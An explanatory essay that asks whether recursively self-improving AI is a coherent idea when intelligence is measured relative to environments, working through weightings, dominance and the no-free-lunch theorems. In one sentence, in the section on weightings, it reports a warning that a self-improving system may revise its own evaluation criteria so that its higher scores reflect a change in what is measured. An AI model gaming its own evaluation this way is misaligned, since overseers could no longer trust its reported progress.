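# Is self-improving intelligence a coherent idea if intelligence depends on the environment?

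## What it means to judge intelligence relative to an environment

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an artificial intelligence could make itself more capable, use the added capability to improve itself further, and so on. The idea dates from the 1960s, and by 2026 a number of start-ups had made it their main aim. Some critics doubt that it has a clear meaning. They argue that an agent is good or bad at particular things in particular environments, and that nobody has a measure of capability that holds across all environments. The AI researcher François Chollet based a 2017 essay on this thought. If nothing is more intelligent in general, it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to make itself more intelligent.

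That is an objection about meaning, so the definitions matter more here than they usually do.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he inferred that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage and traces the later idea of a technological singularity to it.

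Good's definition compares the machine with human beings and requires it to outperform them at every intellectual activity. So the machine is already judged relative to people in the founding text, with no scale or units of intelligence. Because the machine has to win at every activity, nobody has to decide which activities matter more. That decision becomes pressing only for a machine that beats people at some activities and loses at others.

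The term "seed AI" came three decades later. Yudkowsky (1999), a writer on AI, said in a mailing-list message that he had invented it, and explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself "to a higher level of intelligence", uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and stops only when it runs out of hardware or becomes able to build nanotechnology. Where Good listed activities, Yudkowsky refers only to "a higher level of intelligence", and the critics' objection applies to that phrase.

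Not all the proponents, though, believed in a single substance called intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts and admitted a bias against the search for its single essence. This is a view about how intelligence works, and it leaves open whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since a system with many parts can still have a single measure, as a car has a top speed.

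### Agents, environments and scores

An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses them. An *environment* is whatever produces observations and a score in response to the agent's actions. It includes the task, the available tools and any other agents involved, as well as the agent's surroundings. For example, a chess program is in a different environment when it plays a grandmaster than when it plays a beginner.

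*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a cycle in which the agent sends an action and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) defines a policy as a function that gives a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. A policy's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect, which is an expectation because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. V(p, e) denotes this value, or score, for policy p in environment e. In the examples below, scores run from 0 to 1.

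V(p, e) has a value only when both the agent p and the environment e are specified. In practice, this requires specifying more than two things. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) defines an agent's expected performance only for a given state of the agent, a budget for running it, a probability distribution over tasks, and a declared list of outside support, such as access to a teacher. In V(p, e), all of these except the agent's state belong to e.

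An agent's *capability profile* is the list of its scores, one for each environment under consideration. *General capability* means good performance over a stated, broad range of environments, and *universal capability* means good performance over every possible environment. People easily mistake general capability for universal capability, and a good part of the dispute comes from this confusion.

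### Improvement, and improvement at improving

*Self-improvement* is a change that a system causes in itself, after which it scores higher by a stated measure. A change that a system causes in itself is called *self-modification* whether or not the score rises. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a three-level classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with self-modification as the lowest level. The example given is a polymorphic computer virus, which keeps altering its own code without necessarily performing better.

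The requirement to state a measure comes from the field itself rather than from its critics. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning, which says that a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some performance measure, improves with experience.

Self-improvement is *recursive* when it also makes the system better at making the next improvement. In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes an improver from the material it works on. He calls human culture only "weakly" self-improving because accumulated knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work stay roughly constant. In a "strongly" self-improving process, the gains improve the improver itself.

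Two papers from October 2026 give tests for whether an improver has got better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes a system that acts better on a common test from a training procedure that teaches better. The paper compares two procedures by giving each the same starting learner and the same resources, then scoring the learners they produce. *From Grind to Grasp* looks at successive generations. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

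Under both tests, the ability to improve systems is one more score. It is measured in an environment where the available actions are building or altering a system, and the score depends on how well the resulting system performs. Recursive improvement therefore adds an entry to the capability profile but doesn't require a new kind of quantity. The resulting system's performance must also be judged relative to some environment, so anyone who says that an improver has improved has chosen environments twice, once to judge the systems it produces and once to judge the improver itself.

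### Incoherent, impossible, unlikely

Three separate objections to self-improving intelligence are often raised together. The first is that the idea is incoherent, which means it has no consistent meaning. The second is that it is impossible, which means the idea is clear but nothing could fit the description. The third and mildest is that it is unlikely or would be slow. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is impossible but not incoherent, because physics rules it out even though everyone understands what it would do.

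*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses what researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the dictum that an unboundedly self-improving machine cannot exist. Its supporters pointed to decades of learning programs, notably Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, that worked well for a while and then stopped making progress. They also argued from inductive bias, the built-in preferences that let a learner generalise beyond what it has seen. Fast learning needs a strong bias, but a strong bias narrows what the system can learn, so any usable learner has limited generality. Hall found science the most persuasive example against the dictum. The scientific community has no evident upper bound on what it can learn, and a machine of human-level intelligence could be made to emulate it.

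Both sides of that argument assume that "improve" has a clear meaning. The claim that "Eurisko ran out of steam" means that some measure of its progress stopped rising. The dictum is also about improvement without limit, so a machine that improved itself ten times and then got stuck would meet the definition of self-improvement without contradicting the dictum. Newer systems have appeared since 2007. Pu and colleagues describe some in which an editable "meta-agent" rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. These systems are evidence against the claim that all self-improvement is impossible, but they would not persuade a critic who thinks "improve" has no clear meaning, because that critic will ask what the word means in the description of the systems.

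Forecasters ask how likely self-improvement is and how fast it would be. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, cares about the subject because AI capabilities have grown rapidly and it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration. Forecasters can use narrow measures of capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback from AI capability to AI research using a variable that it calls "a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". A reader can understand such a model and still think it wrong, or think its predictions far too fast.

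The three complaints also need different evidence. The charge of incoherence depends on the definitions, so no benchmark result can settle it. If self-improving intelligence is an incoherent idea, predictions that it will be slow are as meaningless as predictions that it will be fast. The idea could also be coherent and self-improvement still turn out to be impossible, or too slow to matter.

### Relative and undefined are different things

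Speed is relative to a frame of reference. Suppose two cars drive east, one at 100 kilometres an hour and the other at 60. Measured from the road, the first is faster. Measured from a lorry driving east at 90, the first car pulls ahead at 10 and the second falls behind at 30, so the second is faster. The order reverses once the lorry goes faster than 80. Even the ranking depends on the frame, but "faster" is still meaningful because the answer is definite once the frame is specified.

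Intelligence tests already score people relative to a larger group. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recall that the original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests instead fit scores to a bell curve centred on 100. Both kinds of score are well defined and predict academic performance quite well. Legg and Hutter still judged this approach unsuitable for machines, partly because the population of machines keeps changing as technology advances. This is a problem for anyone tracking self-improvement, because if the comparison group gets better, an unchanged system's score falls and an improved system's score may stay the same.

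Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another. It then rewrites itself, and the result, agent B, scores 0.6 and 0.7 on the same tasks. Did A improve itself?

The profiles alone do not settle it, because B is worse at the first task by 0.3 and better at the second by 0.5. What is missing is a *weighting*: how much each environment counts when one reduces a capability profile to a single number. Let the first task carry a share w of the weight and the second the remaining 1 − w. Then

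A's total = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

B's total = 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w

The totals are equal when 0.8w = 0.5, or w = 0.625. A ranks higher when the first task carries more than 62.5% of the weight, and B ranks higher when it carries less.

| Weight on first task | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.6, 0.7) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
| 62.5% | 0.6375 | 0.6375 | tie |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.62 | A |

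"B is an improvement on A" is therefore true at equal weights and false at 80%. Without a weighting it is neither true nor false, just as "the second car is faster" is neither until someone says where the observer stands. The sentence is incomplete, which is less serious than a contradiction and easier to fix.

Using a weighted average is also a choice. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) allows any continuous rule for combining task performances under which a gain on one task never lowers the total, and mentions weighted power means as typical. One of these, the weighted geometric mean, multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a very low score like A's 0.2 lowers the total more. Under that rule, A ranks higher only when the first task has more than about 75.5% of the weight. The crossing point moves, but there is still exactly one, and the ranking on either side is definite.

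A critic could fairly object that if any weighting is allowed, a system can improve twice and end up exactly where it began. For example, A could turn into B while the two tasks count equally, then back into A while the first task counts for 80%. Each step is an improvement by the weighting in force at the time. Pu and colleagues warn of a practical version, in which a system revises its own evaluation criteria and its higher scores reflect a change in what is being measured. So the weighting has to stay fixed across the comparison, and ideally there should be a reason for choosing it.

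Consistency alone doesn't give us a reason to choose one measure of intelligence over another. Legg and Hutter remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. That measure is well defined, but hardly anyone would accept it. They also note that different cultures value different mental abilities, and they call the problem of weighting performance in different areas "fundamental" for both human and machine tests. Drivers measure speed relative to the road, which is so obvious a choice that they seldom mention it. It is less clear what, if anything, could determine the weighting for intelligence.

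## The argument that self-improving intelligence makes no sense

If nothing settles how much each environment should count, a critic can say that it is meaningless to call a whole mind "better", and therefore meaningless to talk of a mind making itself better. This argument seldom appears in one place. Its parts come from several writers, not all of whom oppose the idea of self-improving intelligence, and together they run roughly as follows.

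1. An agent performs well or badly only in some environment. This is Chollet's premise, and Yudkowsky quotes his essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)
2. An agent's scores in different environments do not lie on one scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded from this, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his own blog, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
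3. Any rule for combining the scores into one number is arbitrary. Two philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend this premise.
4. A change to a general-purpose system may raise some scores and lower others, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes this point, although he takes the prospect of such software seriously.
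5. So there is no fact about whether the new version is better than the old one.
6. A system improves itself only if its new version is better than its old one. So "an intelligence that improves itself" has no meaning.

The problem is in step 5. If the first four premises are true, whether a system has become more intelligent depends on which environments one picks and how one weights them. Concluding that the question has no answer requires a further premise, which differs by objection. Critics raise four objections: that every measure of intelligence depends on environments, that there is no single scale, that circumstances change along the way, and that a system has no standpoint from which to judge itself.

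### No measure free of environments

Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can be improved regardless of its situation. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and human intelligence in the problem of being human. He doubted that a newly made human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body on the ocean floor. In a later podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he complained that people treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone, the way height is a property of a building. He thinks it comes from a brain, a body and an environment acting together, so "just tweaking a brain" to make it ever smarter makes no sense to him.

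In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky grants that intelligence depends on the environment, and says he knows of no major technical voice in the field who claims that problem-solving can go on independently of it. But a score that depends on two things can still rise when only one of them changes. How well a key opens doors, for example, depends on the locks. If a locksmith files a master key so that it opens nine of a building's ten locks instead of four, the key is better for that building, even though the locks haven't changed.

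To conclude that self-improving intelligence is incoherent because intelligence depends on the environment, a critic must also assume that a comparison is meaningful only if it holds without reference to any environment. Hardly any ordinary comparison would pass that test ("a more effective medicine" wouldn't), and Chollet doesn't seem to apply it. He wrote that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by tuning its brain, just as nobody can raise a factory's throughput by speeding up the conveyor belt. Throughput is a clear quantity, so his analogy is about whether the method would work, not whether the goal makes sense. The essay's title likewise uses the word "impossibility".

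Chollet's later statements are more compatible with self-improvement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he asked for a definition of intelligence that allows two systems to be compared. In a more recent post, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. The blogger Towell, who quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, takes the ratio to be the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that generalise. Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further gains become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. On this view, an agent can become more intelligent but has less and less room to improve. Towell replies that any optimum is relative to a distribution of problems, so human minds are round only in the directions that evolution tested. The two disagree about how near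 the limit is and along which dimensions, but both treat "rounder" as meaningful. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in April 2026 that a rapid rise in scores on his new puzzle test, on which the best models then scored below 1%, would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a December 2025 exchange about the older complaint. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said that general intelligence makes no sense as a concept, because the term is meant for human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has the stronger argument here, since human specialisation is evidence against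 universal capability but not against general capability. But he also said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Kelly had already objected to that sort of reasoning in 2017, because no real machine has unlimited memory or time. So a claim that a system is general should specify the time, memory and data it has, as well as the range of tasks.

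LeCun has since co-written a paper that calls the leading definitions of AGI unmeasurable or inconsistent. The proposed substitute is "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*), a term that still includes a comparison with humans.

### No single scale

Kelly begins by arguing that if intelligence had one dimension, somebody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by it, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways.

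*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that "smarter" can still be meaningful even though intelligence may well have many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and more, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the blog's author, because each of them is better at every component. This is an example of *dominance*, where one agent scores at least as well as another in every environment considered and better in at least one. No weighting of the environments can reverse that ranking.

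Good's ultraintelligent machine, by definition, surpasses human beings at every intellectual activity. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". If he is right, Good's machine will never exist, but his prediction makes sense only if "do better" makes sense. His list of minds that might one day exist also includes one that can create a greater mind, which then creates a yet greater one. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) even allows that human minds can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met.

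A reader commenting on the CITP post raises a better difficulty. People know the component skills of centre fielding, but it is doubtful that they know those of intelligence. Dominance is always relative to a list of tasks, and adding one more (something involving acorns, say) can break it. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, rules out dominance over all possible problems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take the point about lists further by imagining that someone sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights the types, measures a system on each and combines the results. The system might score 3.56 on this Model X, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. Yet they concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric, so arbitrary measures can still agree on some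 comparisons.

Say the old version of a system scores 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 on three tasks, and the new version scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35. There is no dominance, because the new version lost 0.05 on the third task. If that task carries a share w of the weight, the new version's lead is

0.6(1 − w) − 0.05w = 0.6 − 0.65w

which stays positive until w reaches about 0.923. A Model X and a Model Y can disagree about almost everything and still rank the new version higher, unless one of them puts more than 92% of the weight on the third task. The pair of agents in the last section changed places at 62.5%, where reasonable people could easily stand on either side.

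Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially without a linear ordering, because an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. This is a fair objection to many graphs, but a weaker one to the idea of improvement, which requires only that a single comparison have an answer. To show that self-improving intelligence is incoherent, a critic must also claim that "better" is meaningless unless one correct scale ranks every possible pair of agents. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't claim this. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to the goals and environments of interest, which leaves anyone free to choose which ones to consider.

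Yampolskiy proposed measuring gains in intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such tests at best track a wider set of abilities in one species, and that language models don't demonstrate broad capacities by beating the average human on them. Defining improvement as a higher IQ score would give the term a clear meaning, but perhaps not the one people intend when they talk about self-improving intelligence.

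Yampolskiy later makes the premise about gains and losses much stronger, saying that no change is strictly an improvement and that every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others. Kelly appeals to a similar rule from engineering. The rule holds for a design with no slack, but most designs have some, and Yampolskiy gives an example. A program that rewrites other programs to run faster can take its own source code as input. It might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Until the gains run out, each new version does the same job in less time, with no loss elsewhere.

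### Circumstances that shift

Chollet held that intelligence can expand only through "a co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment", meaning that the mind, its senses and limbs, and its surroundings have to develop together. If so, a before-and-after comparison mixes changes in the system with changes in its environment. If a system's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a year, the system may have improved, or its environment may have become easier.

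The remedy is to run the old version in the new surroundings. If it scores 0.4 there, the new version is better in those surroundings, and if it scores 0.7, the new version is worse. This is easy with software, because anyone can keep a copy of the old version, but harder with people. Chollet mentions a human of high potential born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up with a language of fewer than 5,000 words and no writing. Nobody can send that infant to a modern school, but it makes sense to ask how the infant would do there, and the question probably has an answer.

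The incoherence argument therefore needs the premise that two versions of a system can never, even in principle, face the same environment. Chollet's evidence falls well short of showing this. He points out that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, which shows that a mind needs certain surroundings to develop. Yudkowsky responds to this whole line of thought by supposing that an AI needs three days to learn to use an octopus body, and asking why that would matter. Knowing that a system needs some adaptation doesn't tell us how much it needs, and we can score the system after it has adapted.

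### No standpoint for judging itself

Yampolskiy writes that to become more intelligent, a system would have to work out how to test intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. He also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's worry that the top-level structures directing the process have nothing above them to assess changes made to them.

These are serious practical problems, but they make self-improvement incoherent only if a change counts as an improvement exactly when the system can certify it. The definition of self-improvement doesn't include that condition. Kelly's list of possible minds even includes one that can create a greater mind without being self-aware enough to imagine it, which is odd but not contradictory.

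Checking a result is also often easier than producing it. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and went far past human level in three days. It didn't need a wiser judge, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Towell gives an example from biology: no human can follow the reasoning behind the protein structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts, but a laboratory can check them by crystallising the protein and examining its structure. He doubts that people could check a system with such powers in every domain. Where neither a rule nor an experiment can show whether a change is an improvement, a system might well make itself worse and mistake the result for progress. Self-improvement would then be unreliable, but the idea would still make sense.

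Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Yampolskiy had earlier asked the same about software that replaces most of its own code from one generation to the next. The question is whether the old and new versions are one system, and it arises even when everyone agrees that the new version is better.

### Humans and octopuses

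Yudkowsky also has a shorter answer to Chollet that doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. He summarizes part of Chollet's case, "perhaps unfairly" by his own account, as the view that there is no sense in which a human is absolutely smarter than an octopus. He replies that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. Even if we don't call that a gap in intelligence, he argues, a similar gap between people and an AI with different goals would be just as worrying. When Chollet writes that any intelligence is limited by its environment, Yudkowsky answers that this is true of mice too, and humans are still much smarter than mice.

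This reply is an effective challenge. If an argument rules out one AI being more intelligent than another, it should not also rule out people being more intelligent than mice. But the reply depends on measuring intelligence by power over one's surroundings, which Yudkowsky doesn't argue for. That measure is sensible for someone worried about being overpowered, but by the survival test that Legg and Hutter mention, bacteria might rank above both humans and octopuses.

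It is also unclear which agent has the nuclear weapons. No single human could build one alone, and Chollet thinks that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's shared tools rather than in brains. The Moon landings raise the same question. For Yudkowsky, they show how general human intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a human moved to the deep sea or interstellar space would quickly fail at almost all of their plans. Both are right, because the astronauts took their air with them. Anyone scoring the agent on the Moon must first decide whether a spacesuit is part of the agent or part of the environment. The same decision is needed for a self-improving system that buys more computers or hires people.

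### Strength, and steroids in a box

Scott Alexander gives a fuller defence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He treats a concept as a bundle of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many smaller claims, about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, which will probably all be true or all be false. "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" works in the same way. Alexander puts the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76. These figures are close, so the objection that intelligence is too loose a concept to use would apply almost equally to strength.

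He then imagines that someone has put steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Only a strong person can open it, and whoever does can take the steroids and become stronger. That would be a "strength explosion". Alexander himself says it is a rather dull one, but it is easy to understand without a theory of pure strength.

The story depends on steroids building all the muscles, including those that open lids. If the box held something that strengthened only the legs, the person would be stronger by some measures but no better at opening the next box, so the improvement would not be recursive. Alexander counts both writing and iodine supplements as intelligence explosions, but he measures them differently. He says writing let people leave each other what he calls training data, which made them smarter in a practical sense and may or may not have raised their IQ. Iodine supplements added a few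 IQ points. A critic could ask him to pick one measure.

The defence also depends on different abilities tending to go together, which need not have been true. Alexander accepts that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people should give up the word "strength". For AI, he points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to go on mixing superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. If they are right, "intelligence" may turn out to be poor shorthand for those abilities. The longer statement, that a system raised its own scores on a named list of tasks, would still mean the same thing.

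### Close comparisons

Tyson and the grandmother differ greatly in strength, as humans and octopuses do in intelligence. Alexander admits that close cases are different. Tyson might win at boxing while Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, and there may be no objective answer to which is stronger, or to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven. This weakens his defence because a system that improves itself in small steps produces close cases all the time, as each version differs only slightly from the one before. Here is how five successive versions might score on two tasks.

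| Version | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each step lowers the score on one task by 0.05 and raises the score on the other by 0.15 or 0.20. A critic can dispute any single step, because some weighting of the two tasks makes the newer version worse. But a version always beats those at least two steps before it on both tasks. Version 2 beats version 0, version 3 beats version 1, and version 4 beats all but version 3. A critic can therefore dispute every step and still accept that the whole process is an improvement.

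If there were a third task on which the five versions scored 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, no later version would dominate an earlier one, however long one waited. Version 4 would still rank above version 0 if the third task had less than about 58% of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally. But someone who used the system almost entirely for the third task would be right that it had got worse with every step.

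## Why no agent is better across every possible problem

Adding tasks to the list can undo a claim of improvement, as a third task did for the five versions in the last example. If the list contains every possible problem and each counts equally, no method of learning or searching is better than any other. The *no-free-lunch theorems* prove this, and Chollet relied on them when he wrote in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

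### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns a learner that sees some inputs with their correct labels and must guess the labels of other inputs. Each guess is either right or wrong, and only guesses on unseen inputs count, so memorising the examples does not help. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning methods, loosely speaking, the first makes fewer errors on as many problems as the second does.

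The second theorem is about a searcher who wants to find a high value among many places and can learn the value at a place only by looking there. A problem is one way of assigning values to all the places. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two search methods have the same average performance across all such problems. A method that always moves uphill is therefore no better on average at finding a peak than one that always moves downhill or one that moves at random.

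The proof assumes that there are finitely many places and finitely many possible values, which is always true on a digital computer. Repeat visits to a place don't count. Performance depends only on the values found and their order, so a method gets no credit for running faster. The most important assumption is that every problem counts equally.

### Two places to look

The smallest case has two places, a and b, each holding 0 or 1, which makes four possible problems. The table shows what a searcher sees in each.

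| Problem | a holds | b holds | Looking at a first | Looking at b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

Suppose success means finding a 1 on the first look. Looking at a first succeeds in problems 3 and 4, and looking at b first succeeds in problems 2 and 4, so each method succeeds in half the problems. The last two columns contain the same four sequences in a different order, so the methods also tie on average under any other score that depends only on the sequence. No other methods need checking, because a searcher that never looks in the same place twice can choose only where to look first, and one that chooses at random gets an average of the two columns' scores.

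Even with more places to search, a searcher gains nothing by using what it has already seen to decide where to look next, because across all possible problems the values seen carry no information about the rest. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with nineteen inputs and nineteen possible labels. A learner has seen that input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. Most people would guess that input 0 has label 0. Of the 19¹⁶ labellings that fit the three observations, exactly 19¹⁵ give input 0 any particular label, so that guess is right in one case out of nineteen, like every other guess.

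### Removing one problem

Now suppose that problem 2, where a holds 0 and b holds 1, never comes up. Looking at a first succeeds in two of the remaining three problems, and looking at b first succeeds in one. A searcher that switches from starting at b to starting at a doubles its success rate.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that if the problems in a set count equally, all search methods tie if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation when shuffling the values among the places always turns a problem in the set into a problem that is also in the set. With two places, the only shuffle swaps a and b, which turns problem 2 into problem 3, so a closed set must contain both or neither. Removing problem 3 as well therefore restores the tie.

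Closed sets quickly become rare as the number of places grows. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 7 of the 15 non-empty sets of problems are closed with two places, but only 15 of 255 with three and 31 of 65,535 with four. The sets that matter in practice are also unlikely to be closed. On a map of real hills, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the points would put very different heights side by side. Igel and Toussaint prove that a set can't be closed if it limits the height difference between neighbours to less than the full range of heights.

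They also cover unequal weights. All methods tie exactly when any two problems that are shuffles of each other have the same weight. In the small case, write p₁ to p₄ for the weights of the four problems. The lead of looking at a first over looking at b first is

(p₃ + p₄) − (p₂ + p₄) = p₃ − p₂

So the weights of problems 1 and 4 don't affect the comparison, but any difference between the weights of problems 2 and 3 makes one place better to try first.

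### What the tie rules out

If all possible problems are weighted equally, a system that replaces its search rule with another gets neither better nor worse overall. The new rule also can't dominate the old one across every possible problem, because their totals are equal and any gain on some problems is offset by losses on others. In that sense, the theorem rules out universal self-improvement.

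Learning how to improve does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning how to learn, using a toy model of evolution as an illustration. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed response to each of nineteen inputs. Every day one input comes up, and the creatures that respond wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have responded correctly to the first three inputs. But if the original population contained every possible creature in equal numbers, the survivors still do no better than chance on day four.

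Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors who design search methods. Professor Smith's designs have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but that pattern reverses in as many possible universes as it continues in. A self-improving system with a long record of successful rewrites would be in Smith's position. If all possible universes are weighted equally, testing the rewrites first wouldn't help either. The standard practice, cross-validation, is to try candidate methods on data held back from training and keep the best, but Wolpert points out that keeping the worst would work just as well.

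Some improvements fall outside the theorem. A program has improved by an ordinary standard if it does the same search in half the time or stops revisiting places it has already checked. The learning theorem also depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert notes that some methods are better than others under quadratic loss, which penalises a guess by the square of its error. If the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5. A system could improve itself across all possible problems by this measure, but only by hedging instead of trying to predict the answer.

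Wolpert and Macready give every problem the same weight and prove that methods then tie, so "better" still has a meaning in their theorem. The claim that a rewrite is an improvement across all problems, equally weighted, is clear but false. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that claims of general intelligence are "not false but undefined" when nobody has specified a distribution of tasks. That is right about claims that rest on an average, but equal weighting is a distribution, so anyone who cites the no-free-lunch theorem has specified one.

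### Whether every problem should count equally

Wolpert and Macready said in 1997 that they didn't think real problems come with equal weights. In his later account, Wolpert says that the theorems are in no sense an argument for equal weighting, which he regards as a tool for proving other results. He takes the main lesson to be that a method does well when it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) discusses a textbook version of the learning theorem whose worst case spreads the data evenly over all possible inputs. That version no longer applies once we know that the data are concentrated on fewer inputs.

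Wolpert warns that knowing the world has some structure doesn't tell anyone which method to use, a point that people who dismiss the theorem tend to leave out. In the two-place case, someone who knows only that p₂ and p₃ differ still can't decide where to look, because they need to know which is larger. Averaged over all possible weightings, the methods tie again. Igel and Toussaint find that a weighting picked at random has zero probability of producing a tie. Both results are correct because almost every weighting favours one of the two places, and as many favour a as favour b.

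The strongest reason to reject equal weighting is that it would make experience useless as evidence. A coin that had landed heads a thousand times would be no more likely to land heads again. Critics of general intelligence also appeal to experience. After citing the theorem, Chollet argued that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised. If every possible problem counted equally, that record would be no evidence about the next system.

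But nobody can use experience to prove that equal weighting is wrong, either. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that past success can't be the root justification for expecting future success, which is David Hume's problem of induction. Rejecting equal weighting is therefore an assumption, but everybody who learns from experience already makes it, so it seems fair to use when judging machines.

### A ladder of predictors

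The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized Chollet's use of the theorem. MIRI's reply to Chollet quotes Aaronson as calling it the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and as writing that citing it to say anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". The proof is short, and Aaronson is right that real problems aren't random instances. But his objection doesn't settle what "more general" could mean for the problems that do occur.

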